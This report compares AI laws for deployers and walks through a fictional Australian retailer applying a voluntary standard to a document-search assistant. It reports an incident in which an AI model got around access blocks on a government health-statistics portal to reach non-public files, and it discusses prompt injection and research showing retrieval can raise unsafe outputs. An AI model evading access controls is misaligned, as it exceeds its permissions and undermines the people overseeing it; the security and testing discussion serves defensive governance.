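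Texas requires much less of deployers than Colorado does. A private retailer in Texas need not tell customers or applicants that it uses AI, and using a tool to rank applicants breaches the Act only if the retailer intends to discriminate. Colorado's new law applies to such tools regardless of the employer's intent. A rejected applicant there would learn that the tool played a part and could ask for a person to review the decision.

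China comes closest to regulating the quality of answers. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and a retailer with a public chatbot can be a provider. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Under a Chinese technical standard for these services, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. But the test is mainly for political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content, so passing it would not show that a chatbot answers warranty questions correctly. The Interim Measures do not cover tools that an organisation keeps for internal use.

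The American laws are the least secure. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's original statute and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a statute overriding them. A retailer in Denver should therefore prepare for 1 January and watch xAI's lawsuit.

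### What the deployer still decides

For the customer-service chatbot, the EU's AI-specific rules require only a notice, a mark in the text and some support for staff. If a vendor supplies the product, only the staff support is clearly the retailer's duty. The retailer decides whether to test the chatbot before release, how many wrong answers to accept, how often to update the documents, whether to keep conversation logs and when to pass a customer to a person. It also makes nearly all the decisions about the internal assistant.

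In the AI Act, the best-known binding AI law, the EU's legislators deliberately left testing, accuracy and oversight of most ordinary LLM applications to voluntary standards. Article 95 tells the Commission and member states to encourage voluntary codes under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk.

For the ranking tool, by contrast, most of those practices become compulsory from December 2027 if the system is newly designed. Providers will still choose thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unless a harmonised standard sets a figure.

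A retailer that trains its staff, puts a notice on its chatbot and marks every reply could still give one customer in ten the wrong warranty period without breaching Article 4 or Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act leaves consumer law in force, so those customers' protection depends on what that law covers and whether anyone enforces it.

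## Whether general law is enough: Australia from 2019 to 2026

Australia is a useful test because deployers there have never had an AI statute to follow. The country has relied mainly on technology-neutral laws and voluntary guidance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If these are enough, someone harmed by an Australian retailer's software should be able to get a remedy, and the prospect of paying for it should persuade most retailers to test their software before using it.

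### The Air Canada chatbot

The clearest ruling on a company chatbot's wrong answer is a Canadian small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. It concerned bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the bereavement discount, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and, five days later, a return flight. When Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot the following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on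 a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms protected it. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the first argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of the argument, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada.

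To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. Customers had no reason to know that one page was more accurate than another, so they did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the policy page. The argument about contract terms failed because Air Canada never supplied the terms.

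Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted price. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

The decision carries little legal weight. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used an LLM. Rivers also did not have to decide whether a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would have escaped liability.

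The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Applying and adopting the standard through examples* advises Australian businesses that their customers have similar protections. An Australian customer may have an easier case than Moffatt did. The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct whether or not the business was careless, so a retailer could not defend a wrong warranty answer by proving it had tested the assistant. The customer would still have to show that the answer caused her loss.

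### The Trivago penalty

Regulators can enforce the same law. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered the hotel-comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million after the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the consumer-law regulator, sued it. Trivago had told people it could help them find the best deal on a room, but its ranking algorithm gave significant weight to the fees booking sites paid, and users did not know this. The top result was often not the cheapest, and some people overpaid.

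The regulator worked out how the algorithm ranked hotels, so travellers did not have to. The court did not need a law about algorithms because the offence was misleading consumers.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources follows the case with an invented booking company, TravelCo.com, that avoids the same mistake. The company stops advertising the "cheapest" price and puts a notice about its commercial arrangements beside every search, but does not change its ranking. A company can often comply with consumer law by changing what it claims about its software. That would not help the appliance retailer much, because when its assistant misstates a warranty, the answer itself is the misleading claim.

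### Other laws that apply to a retailer

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* lists general laws by the type of harm they cover. The main ones apply to the appliance retailer roughly as follows.

| Law | What it requires | How the retailer might breach it | What stands in the way of enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer law | No misleading statements; services provided with due care and skill | The assistant tells a customer she cannot return a faulty kettle | She has to find out that the answer was wrong |
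| Privacy law | Collect only the personal information needed, keep it accurate and protect it | The assistant asks for a customer's gender before answering a warranty question | Most businesses with turnover below A$3 million are exempt |
| Anti-discrimination law | No excluding or disproportionately disadvantaging people because of a protected attribute, such as sex | The ranking tool puts women lower | An applicant sees only her own result |
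| Negligence | Reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to people to whom the business owes a duty | The assistant says a kettle with a damaged cord is safe, and a customer gets hurt | She has to prove that the lack of care caused the injury |
| Directors' duties | Care and diligence in governing risks, including those from AI | The board approves the assistant without asking about security | Customers cannot usually enforce these duties themselves |

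Rules for particular sectors add to these, though few apply to an ordinary retailer. Financial firms must manage risk and protect their systems. Energy and telecommunications companies have obligations about access to essential services, which could matter if customers could reach the company only through a chatbot.

Australian discrimination law covers more than the Texas AI statute. In Australia, the retailer can break the law by using a ranking tool that disproportionately affects women, even if nobody there intended that effect. Under the Texas statute, unequal results alone do not prove a breach.

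One badly made chatbot can breach several of these laws at once. In another of the department's hypothetical examples, a retailer called NewCo, with 50 employees and turnover of A$3.5 million, buys a chatbot and launches it within a week. The chatbot asks customers their gender and offers unauthorised discounts only to those who answer "male". Staff then refuse to honour the discounts. The department identifies possible breaches of consumer, privacy and discrimination law. If NewCo's turnover had been A$2.9 million, the small-business exemption would probably have removed the privacy breach.

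### Disclosing automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose in their privacy policies any use of software to make, or contribute substantially to, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this includes ordinary software as well as AI. Under the privacy regulator's guidance, the duty applies even if a manager checks the output. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes this guidance as broad.

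The retailer should therefore disclose its applicant-ranking tool. It probably does not need to disclose the warranty assistant, as long as staff decide on refunds and little money is at stake. An LLM used to decide who could pay in instalments would be much more likely to require disclosure.

The duty gives applicants little. A job applicant has to open the privacy policy to learn that the retailer uses such a tool, and the policy will not explain how the tool ranked her. The EU's coming rules for high-risk systems will require direct notice to applicants and give them a right to an explanation.

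### Losses that nobody claims

Moffatt knew about the loss, kept a screenshot and waited 15 months from the first chat for a decision. A customer whose claim a chatbot wrongly refuses is in a weaker position. If her kettle fails after five weeks, Australian law normally entitles her to a remedy from the retailer whatever the chatbot tells her, but she will not ask for one if she believes the chatbot.

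Such claims may put little pressure on the retailer. Suppose, for illustration, that its assistant answers 1,000 warranty questions a month and wrongly turns away 2% of the customers, each with a faulty A$60 kettle. Over a year, 240 customers lose A$14,400 between them. If one in twenty disputes the answer and gets a refund, the retailer pays 12 refunds, or A$720. Testing that costs A$5,000 would cost more than it saved in refunds, even if it removed every error. The retailer may also lose some repeat business, but customers who never discover the mistake have no reason to shop elsewhere.

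A regulator's penalty could be far larger than A$14,400, as Trivago's was. But the regulator first has to notice a pattern, and the conversation logs that would reveal it belong to the retailer or its vendor. In the NewCo example, the discrimination became public through a viral Reddit thread. Job applicants never see their rankings, so they cannot compare them online as shoppers can with discount codes.

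Proving the cause of a loss can be just as difficult. Suppose the ranking tool puts an applicant 40th because of a fault, and the retailer interviews the top ten. If a correct ranking would have put her eighth, she lost an interview because of the fault, though perhaps not a job. If it would have put her 12th, she would not have been interviewed anyway. A negligence claim depends on which of these happened, and she cannot tell without everyone else's rankings. Discrimination law may give her a claim for unequal treatment itself, but she still needs evidence that it occurred.

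The last problem is timing, because a retailer that releases an untested assistant usually breaks no law until the assistant misleads or harms someone. In November 2024 a Senate committee asked for new economy-wide legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reports that the committee wanted those uses to include general-purpose models such as LLMs.

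The government's own example gives the committee some support. In the version where NewCo follows the voluntary standard, the head of sales tests the chatbot with a planned discount and finds the bias before any customer does. She then restricts the chatbot to helping staff find company documents. The example is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often testing works, but it illustrates the difference between preventing a breach and facing its consequences.

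### The government's reply

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says its standard creates no new legal obligations and is meant to help organisations comply with existing ones. On this view, a retailer that fears a case like Trivago's has good reason to run the tests guardrail 4 recommends. That seems right for mistakes that customers or regulators are likely to notice. It is less convincing for the wrongly refused refunds, because nobody complains about them and the retailer therefore has little to fear.

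The Productivity Commission backed this approach. In its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. The comparison does not settle the argument, because although Australia has no single law for everything that uses electricity, it does require an electric kettle to meet safety rules before a shop can sell it.

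### How the policy changed

Australia began with the AI Ethics Principles in 2019. On 5 September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposed mandatory guardrails. Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024) puts the deadline for comments at 4 October, which left only four weeks to respond. The shorter Guidance for AI Adoption followed on 21 October 2025. With the National AI Plan in December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in favour of voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws.

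That position lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national standards for large data centres and AI training, with legislation expected in early 2027. He set up an Office of AI in his department the same day. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the standards will include mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protections for Australian creators. The law firm Lander & Rogers concluded that AI regulation was "firmly back on the agenda", though with little detail.

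Five days later, ministers published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They planned to:

- legislate a digital duty of care for AI companies;
- consult on further privacy reform;
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum with employers and unions;
- examine consumer-law options on risks such as surveillance pricing (using data about shoppers to set prices) and agentic commerce (AI agents that buy and sell);
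- develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

By proposing a duty of care, the government partly concedes the critics' point about timing. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* contrasts the duty with the Online Safety Act's existing model, which relies on users' complaints. Under a duty of care, companies would have to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs.

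### The Medicare portal

An incident in June led the government to propose stricter rules for developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal and reached non-public files. Medicare is Australia's public health-insurance system. The government said the model obtained no personal details, only aggregate statistics that have since become public.

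OpenAI did not tell the government about the incident until September, when it wrote to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese made his announcements in July, before the government knew, so the incident cannot explain the initial return to regulation, although it explains much of what happened next.

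The government ordered a quick review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. These included considering whether to require reports, by set deadlines, when AI systems misbehave. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no new duty.

Albanese also announced six duties for AI companies that day, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists. Companies would have to:

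1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models;
3. tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The government has only announced a regulator to enforce these duties, although So writes that it "has established" one. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that future legislation will create the regulator, and the government has not given a date for the bill or the size of the penalties. OpenAI has promised to work with the government on the drafting.

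A day later, it emerged that the government was also considering making it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against its models causing harm (Dynamic Business, *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*).

### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August to examine AI's risks and opportunities and whether existing law was adequate. In October, the committee sent Albanese a letter with early advice, mostly about developers. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

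The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations and again focused heavily on developers. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* mentions conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia.

The recommendations that most directly affect ordinary businesses are milder. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools, and proposed programmes and awareness campaigns to help businesses, especially small ones, benefit from AI. A retailer could legally ignore that encouragement. The government has yet to decide which recommendations to adopt.

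### Which measures apply to the retailer

The six duties would not bind the appliance retailer, because the government limits them to frontier AI companies, which it defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. A retailer that buys access to such a model, or a finished assistant built on one, does not develop it. The September consultation paper on the national standards is also narrow. Neely reports that its first proposals cover data centres of at least 30 megawatts and safety conditions for frontier training. Baker McKenzie expects the standards to also "guide responsible usage of AI", which could eventually affect deployers, but nobody has yet published such a duty.

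Privacy reform is much more likely to affect the retailer. On 31 August the government released a draft bill to amend the Privacy Act, which applies across the economy. The Australian Government's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) describes a "fair and reasonable" test, meant to stop companies collecting more information than they need, and a right to have personal information erased. Under that right, a customer might be able to make the retailer delete chats containing her details. But the bill "remains subject to further consideration", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*.

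The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced another bill in September to regulate automated decisions, but it is not relevant here. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, describes safeguards only for Commonwealth government bodies.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it give the retailer duties? |
| --- | --- | --- |
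| Consumer, discrimination and negligence law | In force | Yes |
| Disclosure of automated decisions | Law, starting on 10 December | Yes, if the Privacy Act covers the retailer and software helps make significant decisions |
| 2019 principles, 2024 standard, 2025 guidance | Voluntary | No, unless a contract requires them |
| Privacy reform | Draft bill; comments closed on 18 September | Yes, if passed and the Privacy Act covers the retailer |
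| Digital duty of care | Draft bill | Unclear; ministers describe it as a duty on AI companies |
| Consumer-law changes on surveillance pricing and agentic commerce | Options under examination | Possibly |
| National standards for data centres and AI training | Legislation expected in early 2027 | Not under the first proposals |
| Six duties and a new regulator | Announced; no date for a bill | No |
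| Criminal offence for failing to prevent harm | Under consideration | No, as described so far |
| Chaney's bill on automated decisions | Before the House of Representatives | No |
| Parliamentary committee's recommendations | With the government | No, though it may face encouragement to consult staff |

The return to regulation has therefore changed less for ordinary deployers than the headlines suggest. The measures most likely to bind the retailer are general laws or amendments to them, much as the Productivity Commission recommended. No such measure in force or about to start expressly requires the retailer to test the assistant's warranty answers before customers see them, and Australia's detailed advice on how to do that is still voluntary.

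## Applying a voluntary standard to a retrieval-augmented assistant

Voluntary guidance helps a deployer only if it is specific enough to follow. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources invented NewCo, a fictional 50-person retailer, to show its voluntary standard at work, so the example should be an easy test of whether the standard is specific enough. NewCo kept its biased chatbot away from customers and gave staff a tool for finding documents. The department ends the example with happier customers and more productive staff, but does not describe how anyone checked the staff tool.

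To extend the department's example, suppose NewCo buys a RAG assistant from a vendor and connects it to 4,000 documents, including product manuals, returns policies, promotion terms and internal procedures. Staff ask it 2,000 questions a month, often while a customer is on the phone.

NewCo would probably start with *Foundations*, the shorter version of the 2025 guidance, which the National Artificial Intelligence Centre wrote for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways. The Australian Government's *Choose a solution* lists systems that search or summarise documents among the tools suited to everyday, low-risk tasks. But the longer version has the detail NewCo needs, and a table matching the ten old guardrails to the new clauses. Some of the table's entries are wrong. For example, it lists the information suppliers should disclose under clause 4.5.2, which does not exist,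 instead of clause 4.3.2.

### Deciding who is accountable

The first practice corresponds to guardrail 1 and parts of guardrail 5. In the department's example, the head of sales chooses the developer, negotiates the contract, launches the system and monitors it. For the staff assistant, NewCo gives this role to the head of customer service, who hears the complaints when an answer is wrong. It makes the managing director responsible for AI use overall.

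A RAG assistant also needs people to look after its documents, and no single manager can know whether all 4,000 are current. The guidance recommends that organisations document their data sources but does not mention owners for them. NewCo divides the documents into ten collections and gives each one an owner.

NewCo also has to decide whether it is only a deployer. If its own IT manager connected the model to the documents, NewCo would also have to follow the clauses for developers, such as building in a way for people to intervene. If it sets the passage length and writes the assistant's instructions in the vendor's software, it falls somewhere between a deployer and a developer. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that the amount of customisation may matter but does not specify how much would make a deployer a developer.

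The record for this practice can fit on one page listing the owners, what each may decide (including who can switch the assistant off), and which jobs belong to the vendor.

### Finding out whom the answers affect

Under the second practice, which covers guardrails 7 and 10, NewCo identifies three groups: staff who use the assistant directly, customers who receive its mistakes second-hand, and employees and customers named in the documents, who may never learn that the tool exists.

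NewCo talks to its support staff, reads recent complaints and decides what the assistant is for. The assistant may answer questions about products, deliveries, returns and promotions, but not about individual employees, job applicants, injuries or legal disputes. NewCo records this in a statement of scope and lists the possible harms to each affected group. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre wants the statement to include foreseeable misuse.

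People also need a way to challenge the assistant's answers. Customers cannot see the assistant, so NewCo gives staff a button to press when something looks wrong. It saves the question, the retrieved passages and the answer to a log, which will not include mistakes that nobody notices. If a customer disputes an answer, a supervisor checks the original document. Each month the head of customer service looks for patterns in the log, because five complaints about one promotion may all come from the same faulty page.

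### Assessing the risks, step by step

The third practice, risk assessment, replaces guardrail 2. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to trace the "sources and pathways" through which a system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and consequences, choose controls and reassess the risk afterwards. It does not name the pathways for a RAG assistant, so NewCo has to work them out from how the software operates.

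| Failure | How it might happen at NewCo | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated or missing document | The index holds last year's returns policy as well as this year's | Give every document an owner and a review date; remove old versions; let the assistant reply that it found nothing |
| Wrong passage found | A question about a refurbished item brings up the terms for new ones | Split documents at section breaks, keep headings with their passages, and search by product code as well as meaning |
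| Unsupported answer | The passage promises 12 months' warranty, and the answer adds cover for accidental damage | Tell the model to use only the passages; show the passage beside the answer; have software flag claims that the passage does not support |
| Staff shown files they may not see | A question about overtime brings up a confidential payroll memo | Apply each person's file permissions during the search, before any text reaches the model |
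| Personal data in the index | Complaint letters contain customers' addresses and health details | Leave those folders out, or remove the personal details; delete index entries along with the original files |
| Hostile instructions inside a document | A file from outside the company contains text meant to steer the model | Index only files from approved sources; give the assistant no power to send messages, pay money or change records |

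Errors compound across the first three steps. Suppose NewCo's index holds a current document for 97% of questions, the search then finds the right passage 92% of the time, and the model stays within that passage 95% of the time. If a failure at any step spoils the answer, staff get a good answer about 85% of the time (0.97 × 0.92 × 0.95). That leaves roughly 300 bad answers a month. A perfect model would raise the share of good answers only to 89%, so NewCo might do better to spend its money on improving the search.

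The last three failures are probably rarer but can do more damage. Showing one payroll memo to someone unauthorized is a serious breach even if every warranty answer is correct. NewCo records these failures in a risk register, which gives each one a rating, a control, an owner and a next review date. A manager who did not know how a RAG system works could fill in the same register with one line, "wrong answers, medium risk", and the guidance would not clearly show that this was inadequate.

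### What the RAG-specific guidance adds

Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, who work together as the DSK, have published guidance that deals much more directly with how retrieval-augmented systems work. Their *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) interprets European privacy law, so it does not bind an Australian retailer, but most of its technical advice applies anywhere.

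The authorities want organisations to check regularly that their documents are current and complete. Before splitting them into passages, the organisation should strip out page numbers, headers and footers, which add clutter. Each passage should hold a complete unit of meaning, so that a rule stays with its exception. Even with careful splitting, if a condition and its consequence are pages apart, the search may find only one of them. The model that converts text into vectors should also suit the language of the documents.

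DSK also warns that an LLM may answer from what it learned in training even when a document contradicts it. The authorities suggest instructing the model to answer only from the sources, but accept that this does not always work. They are sceptical of adding web search because an organisation can rarely check that the results are accurate and lawfully used.

The authorities see a confidentiality advantage in RAG because an organisation can restrict who searches which part of an index and can delete entries, neither of which it can do with facts stored inside a model. NewCo should therefore keep confidential files in the index and not let the vendor train a model on them. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data-protection commissioner (BayLfD), adds that other users of the same model should not see internal information if the organisation's system is properly configured and either sealed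 off or strictly separated from theirs.

Limiting personal data to its original purpose is harder. Customers who wrote complaint letters wanted NewCo to settle their complaints, and NewCo might need a new justification for using those letters to answer other people's questions. The model could also combine a name in a letter with something it learned about that person in training, and DSK points out that readers of the answer might not notice.

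NewCo can fill in more of the register from two general lists, though neither specifies how much of any risk to accept. NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends that organisations document how they adapted a model, including by RAG, and verify the sources and citations in its output before and after release. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks for LLM applications. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection, or hostile instructions, first. It also has an entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which covers poor access controls and leaks between customers who share an index.

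### Safe models, safe documents and unsafe answers

An assistant that answers from a company's own vetted documents may be no safer than a bare model. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested the effect of retrieval on eleven models, using 5,592 harmful questions that a model should decline. Each model answered every question once from its own knowledge and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and a separate model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

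Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain little of this, because only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any. With safe documents alone, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate was 11.4%, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, at 0.7% compared with 0.3%. In some cases the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose, such as turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added information from its training, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

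NewCo's staff are unlikely to ask for help evading the police, so the headline result matters less to them than a side experiment with harmless questions. An and colleagues gave the models five irrelevant paragraphs and told them to answer only from those, so a model that followed this instruction would have got nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 2.9%, which means they used information from their training. At NewCo, a model that cannot find the warranty terms might supply a typical warranty from its training, and it would sound just as confident. When the paragraphs did contain the answer, the best model got 77.8% right.

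These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The search method was also an older one that matches words rather than meanings. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) repeated the safety test with five newer open models and controlled which documents each model saw. The study used 346 harmful questions and supplied either no documents, a set containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents.

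Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, accurately answered 15.9% of the harmful questions without documents and 82.9% with documents that contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their normal rate or below it, while Phi-4 and Qwen stayed above theirs. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore support the earlier finding about safe documents for only some models. They tested no commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service.

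This gives NewCo a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals to protect confidential information. If the alarm codes are in the index, it is safest to assume that the assistant will give them to anyone who asks. The results also show why testing the bare model is a poor substitute for testing the whole assistant. Retrieval made several models less safe, yet most of the attack prompts that had worked on bare Llama-3-8B failed when An and colleagues tried them with retrieval.

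### Telling staff and customers

The fourth practice combines guardrails 6, 8 and 9. The longer guidance lists what goes in the register of AI systems. NewCo's entry for the assistant records the owner, purpose, model, document collections, known limits, risks, acceptance criteria, test results and review dates. NewCo updates the entry when the vendor changes the model.

Staff already know they are using AI. NewCo decides they also need to see the source and date of every document behind an answer, and a warning that the assistant may miss exceptions.

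It is less clear what to tell customers. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers disclosure especially important where AI influences decisions, generates content that could meaningfully affect people, or could pass for a human. A staff member reading a generated summary aloud to a customer is a borderline case. NewCo puts a notice on its help page and labels emails that staff send without rewriting the assistant's draft. Another careful retailer might tell only its staff. NewCo keeps a short note of its reasons with the register entry.

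The longer guidance also advises organisations to choose more explainable systems "wherever possible". If NewCo followed this literally, it would buy a search tool that displays passages without generating answers, which would rule out unsupported answers. NewCo keeps the generated answers because staff have little time to read during a call, and it records this in the note too.

### Testing and monitoring

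The fifth practice covers guardrails 3 and 4. NewCo decides which conditions the assistant must meet, tests it on its own documents, and has the head of customer service sign the release. NewCo must choose its own pass marks and the number of test questions. It keeps the test report and the signed decision, with reasons, as records.

The 2024 standard also calls for adversarial testing of LLM systems. A few employees could try to get the assistant to reveal payroll files, and the IT manager could put a harmless instruction in a test document to see whether the assistant follows it.

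The versions of the guidance differ on whether NewCo's tests need an independent review. *Foundations* makes it optional. In the longer version, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre calls for an independent review, internal or external, of general-purpose systems such as LLMs, but a note in its definitions acknowledges that generative AI can be restricted to a narrow set of tasks. NewCo could argue that its assistant is narrow, but asking the finance manager to check the results would be quicker.

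Testing must continue after release because the system can change. The centre gives the example of a system that receives more training data, but a RAG assistant can also change without any training, when a colleague uploads a new policy or the vendor replaces the model. After either event, NewCo asks the assistant the same fixed set of questions and keeps the scores.

### Keeping a person in control

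The sixth practice keeps the idea behind guardrail 5, although the centre's table maps most of that guardrail's clauses to the first and fifth practices. NewCo already has a person between the assistant and the customer, but this helps only if that person checks the assistant's output. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources names over-reliance on AI output as a key risk that may change as users become more familiar with a system.

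NewCo could require staff to read the source for every answer. Checking 2,000 answers a month at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, which might cancel out the time the assistant saves. NewCo decides to require the check only when an answer refuses a customer something, promises money or concerns safety. If 300 answers a month meet those conditions, the checks take two and a half hours, but an error in the other 1,700 will probably get through.

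The head of customer service can switch the assistant off, and staff then return to the shared folders and ordinary search. NewCo records the checking rule, who has been trained, and each time someone stops the system. Under the guidance, oversight should match the stakes, so both NewCo's rule and a stricter one would plausibly comply.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published some detail about GOV.UK Chat, a RAG assistant that answers the public's questions from the government's website. Work on it began with a prototype in July 2023, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). After trials, the government fully integrated it into the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to use the assistant, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

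The builders of GOV.UK Chat adopted many of the controls that NewCo needs. DSIT's public record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes an assistant that draws only on GOV.UK content and instructs the model to ignore its training data. An archived government page, also titled *GOV.UK Chat*, reports that the team removed personal data from the pages the model reads, assessed the effects on privacy and had people attack the system to find weaknesses. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the assistant runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) adds that the assistant does not attempt to give advice and shows people when to check the original guidance.

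Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits to the data scientists' work and to better models. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. According to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, the pilots included a manual review of over 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average.

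These are the builders' own figures, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish a trivial slip from an answer that costs somebody a benefit payment. They are still a useful guide to what is achievable. If NewCo's assistant were also 90% accurate, staff would get about 200 inaccurate answers a month. NewCo has a smaller and simpler set of documents, but no data scientists. Much of what it holds is also not public, a problem the British team largely avoided because everything on GOV.UK is.

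### What the supplier has to disclose

NewCo needs information from developers to do much of this. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources asks developers to tell deployers about a system's capabilities and limits, technical design, relevant test results, known risks and biases, data management, security and disclosure features. It asks deployers to describe how they expect to use the system and to report faults. But developers need only share "as much as possible" while protecting commercially sensitive information, and they can refuse to do even that.

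The Australian Government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) gives small buyers a starting point. It suggests asking how the supplier handles incidents and what safeguards exist for serious failures, and getting key answers in writing. A good supplier can explain the main risks in plain language. NewCo also needs answers specific to a RAG assistant, some of which matter more than others.

| What NewCo needs to know | Why | If the supplier refuses |
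| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model the assistant uses, and notice of changes | A new model can answer the same question differently | Repeat the test questions every month |
| Test results for the whole assistant | They reveal known weaknesses | Test more thoroughly with NewCo's own documents |
| How long a deleted document stays in the index | Old policies and personal data may linger | Delete a dummy document and keep asking about it |
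| How the search applies file permissions | One mistake could expose confidential files | Index only documents that every employee may read |
| Which passages the assistant used for each answer | Without them, NewCo cannot trace an error | Buy another product |
| Where questions and documents go, who keeps them and whether anyone trains on them | NewCo remains responsible for its customers' data | Buy another product |

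If the vendor says nothing about the first three points, NewCo can test the tool instead, because it owns the documents and can check whether the answers match them. Testing cannot show what happens to the data on the vendor's servers. The vendor may also know little about how the developer trained the underlying model. NewCo can probably accept that for a tool that answers questions about returns, but it would matter much more if the tool judged people.

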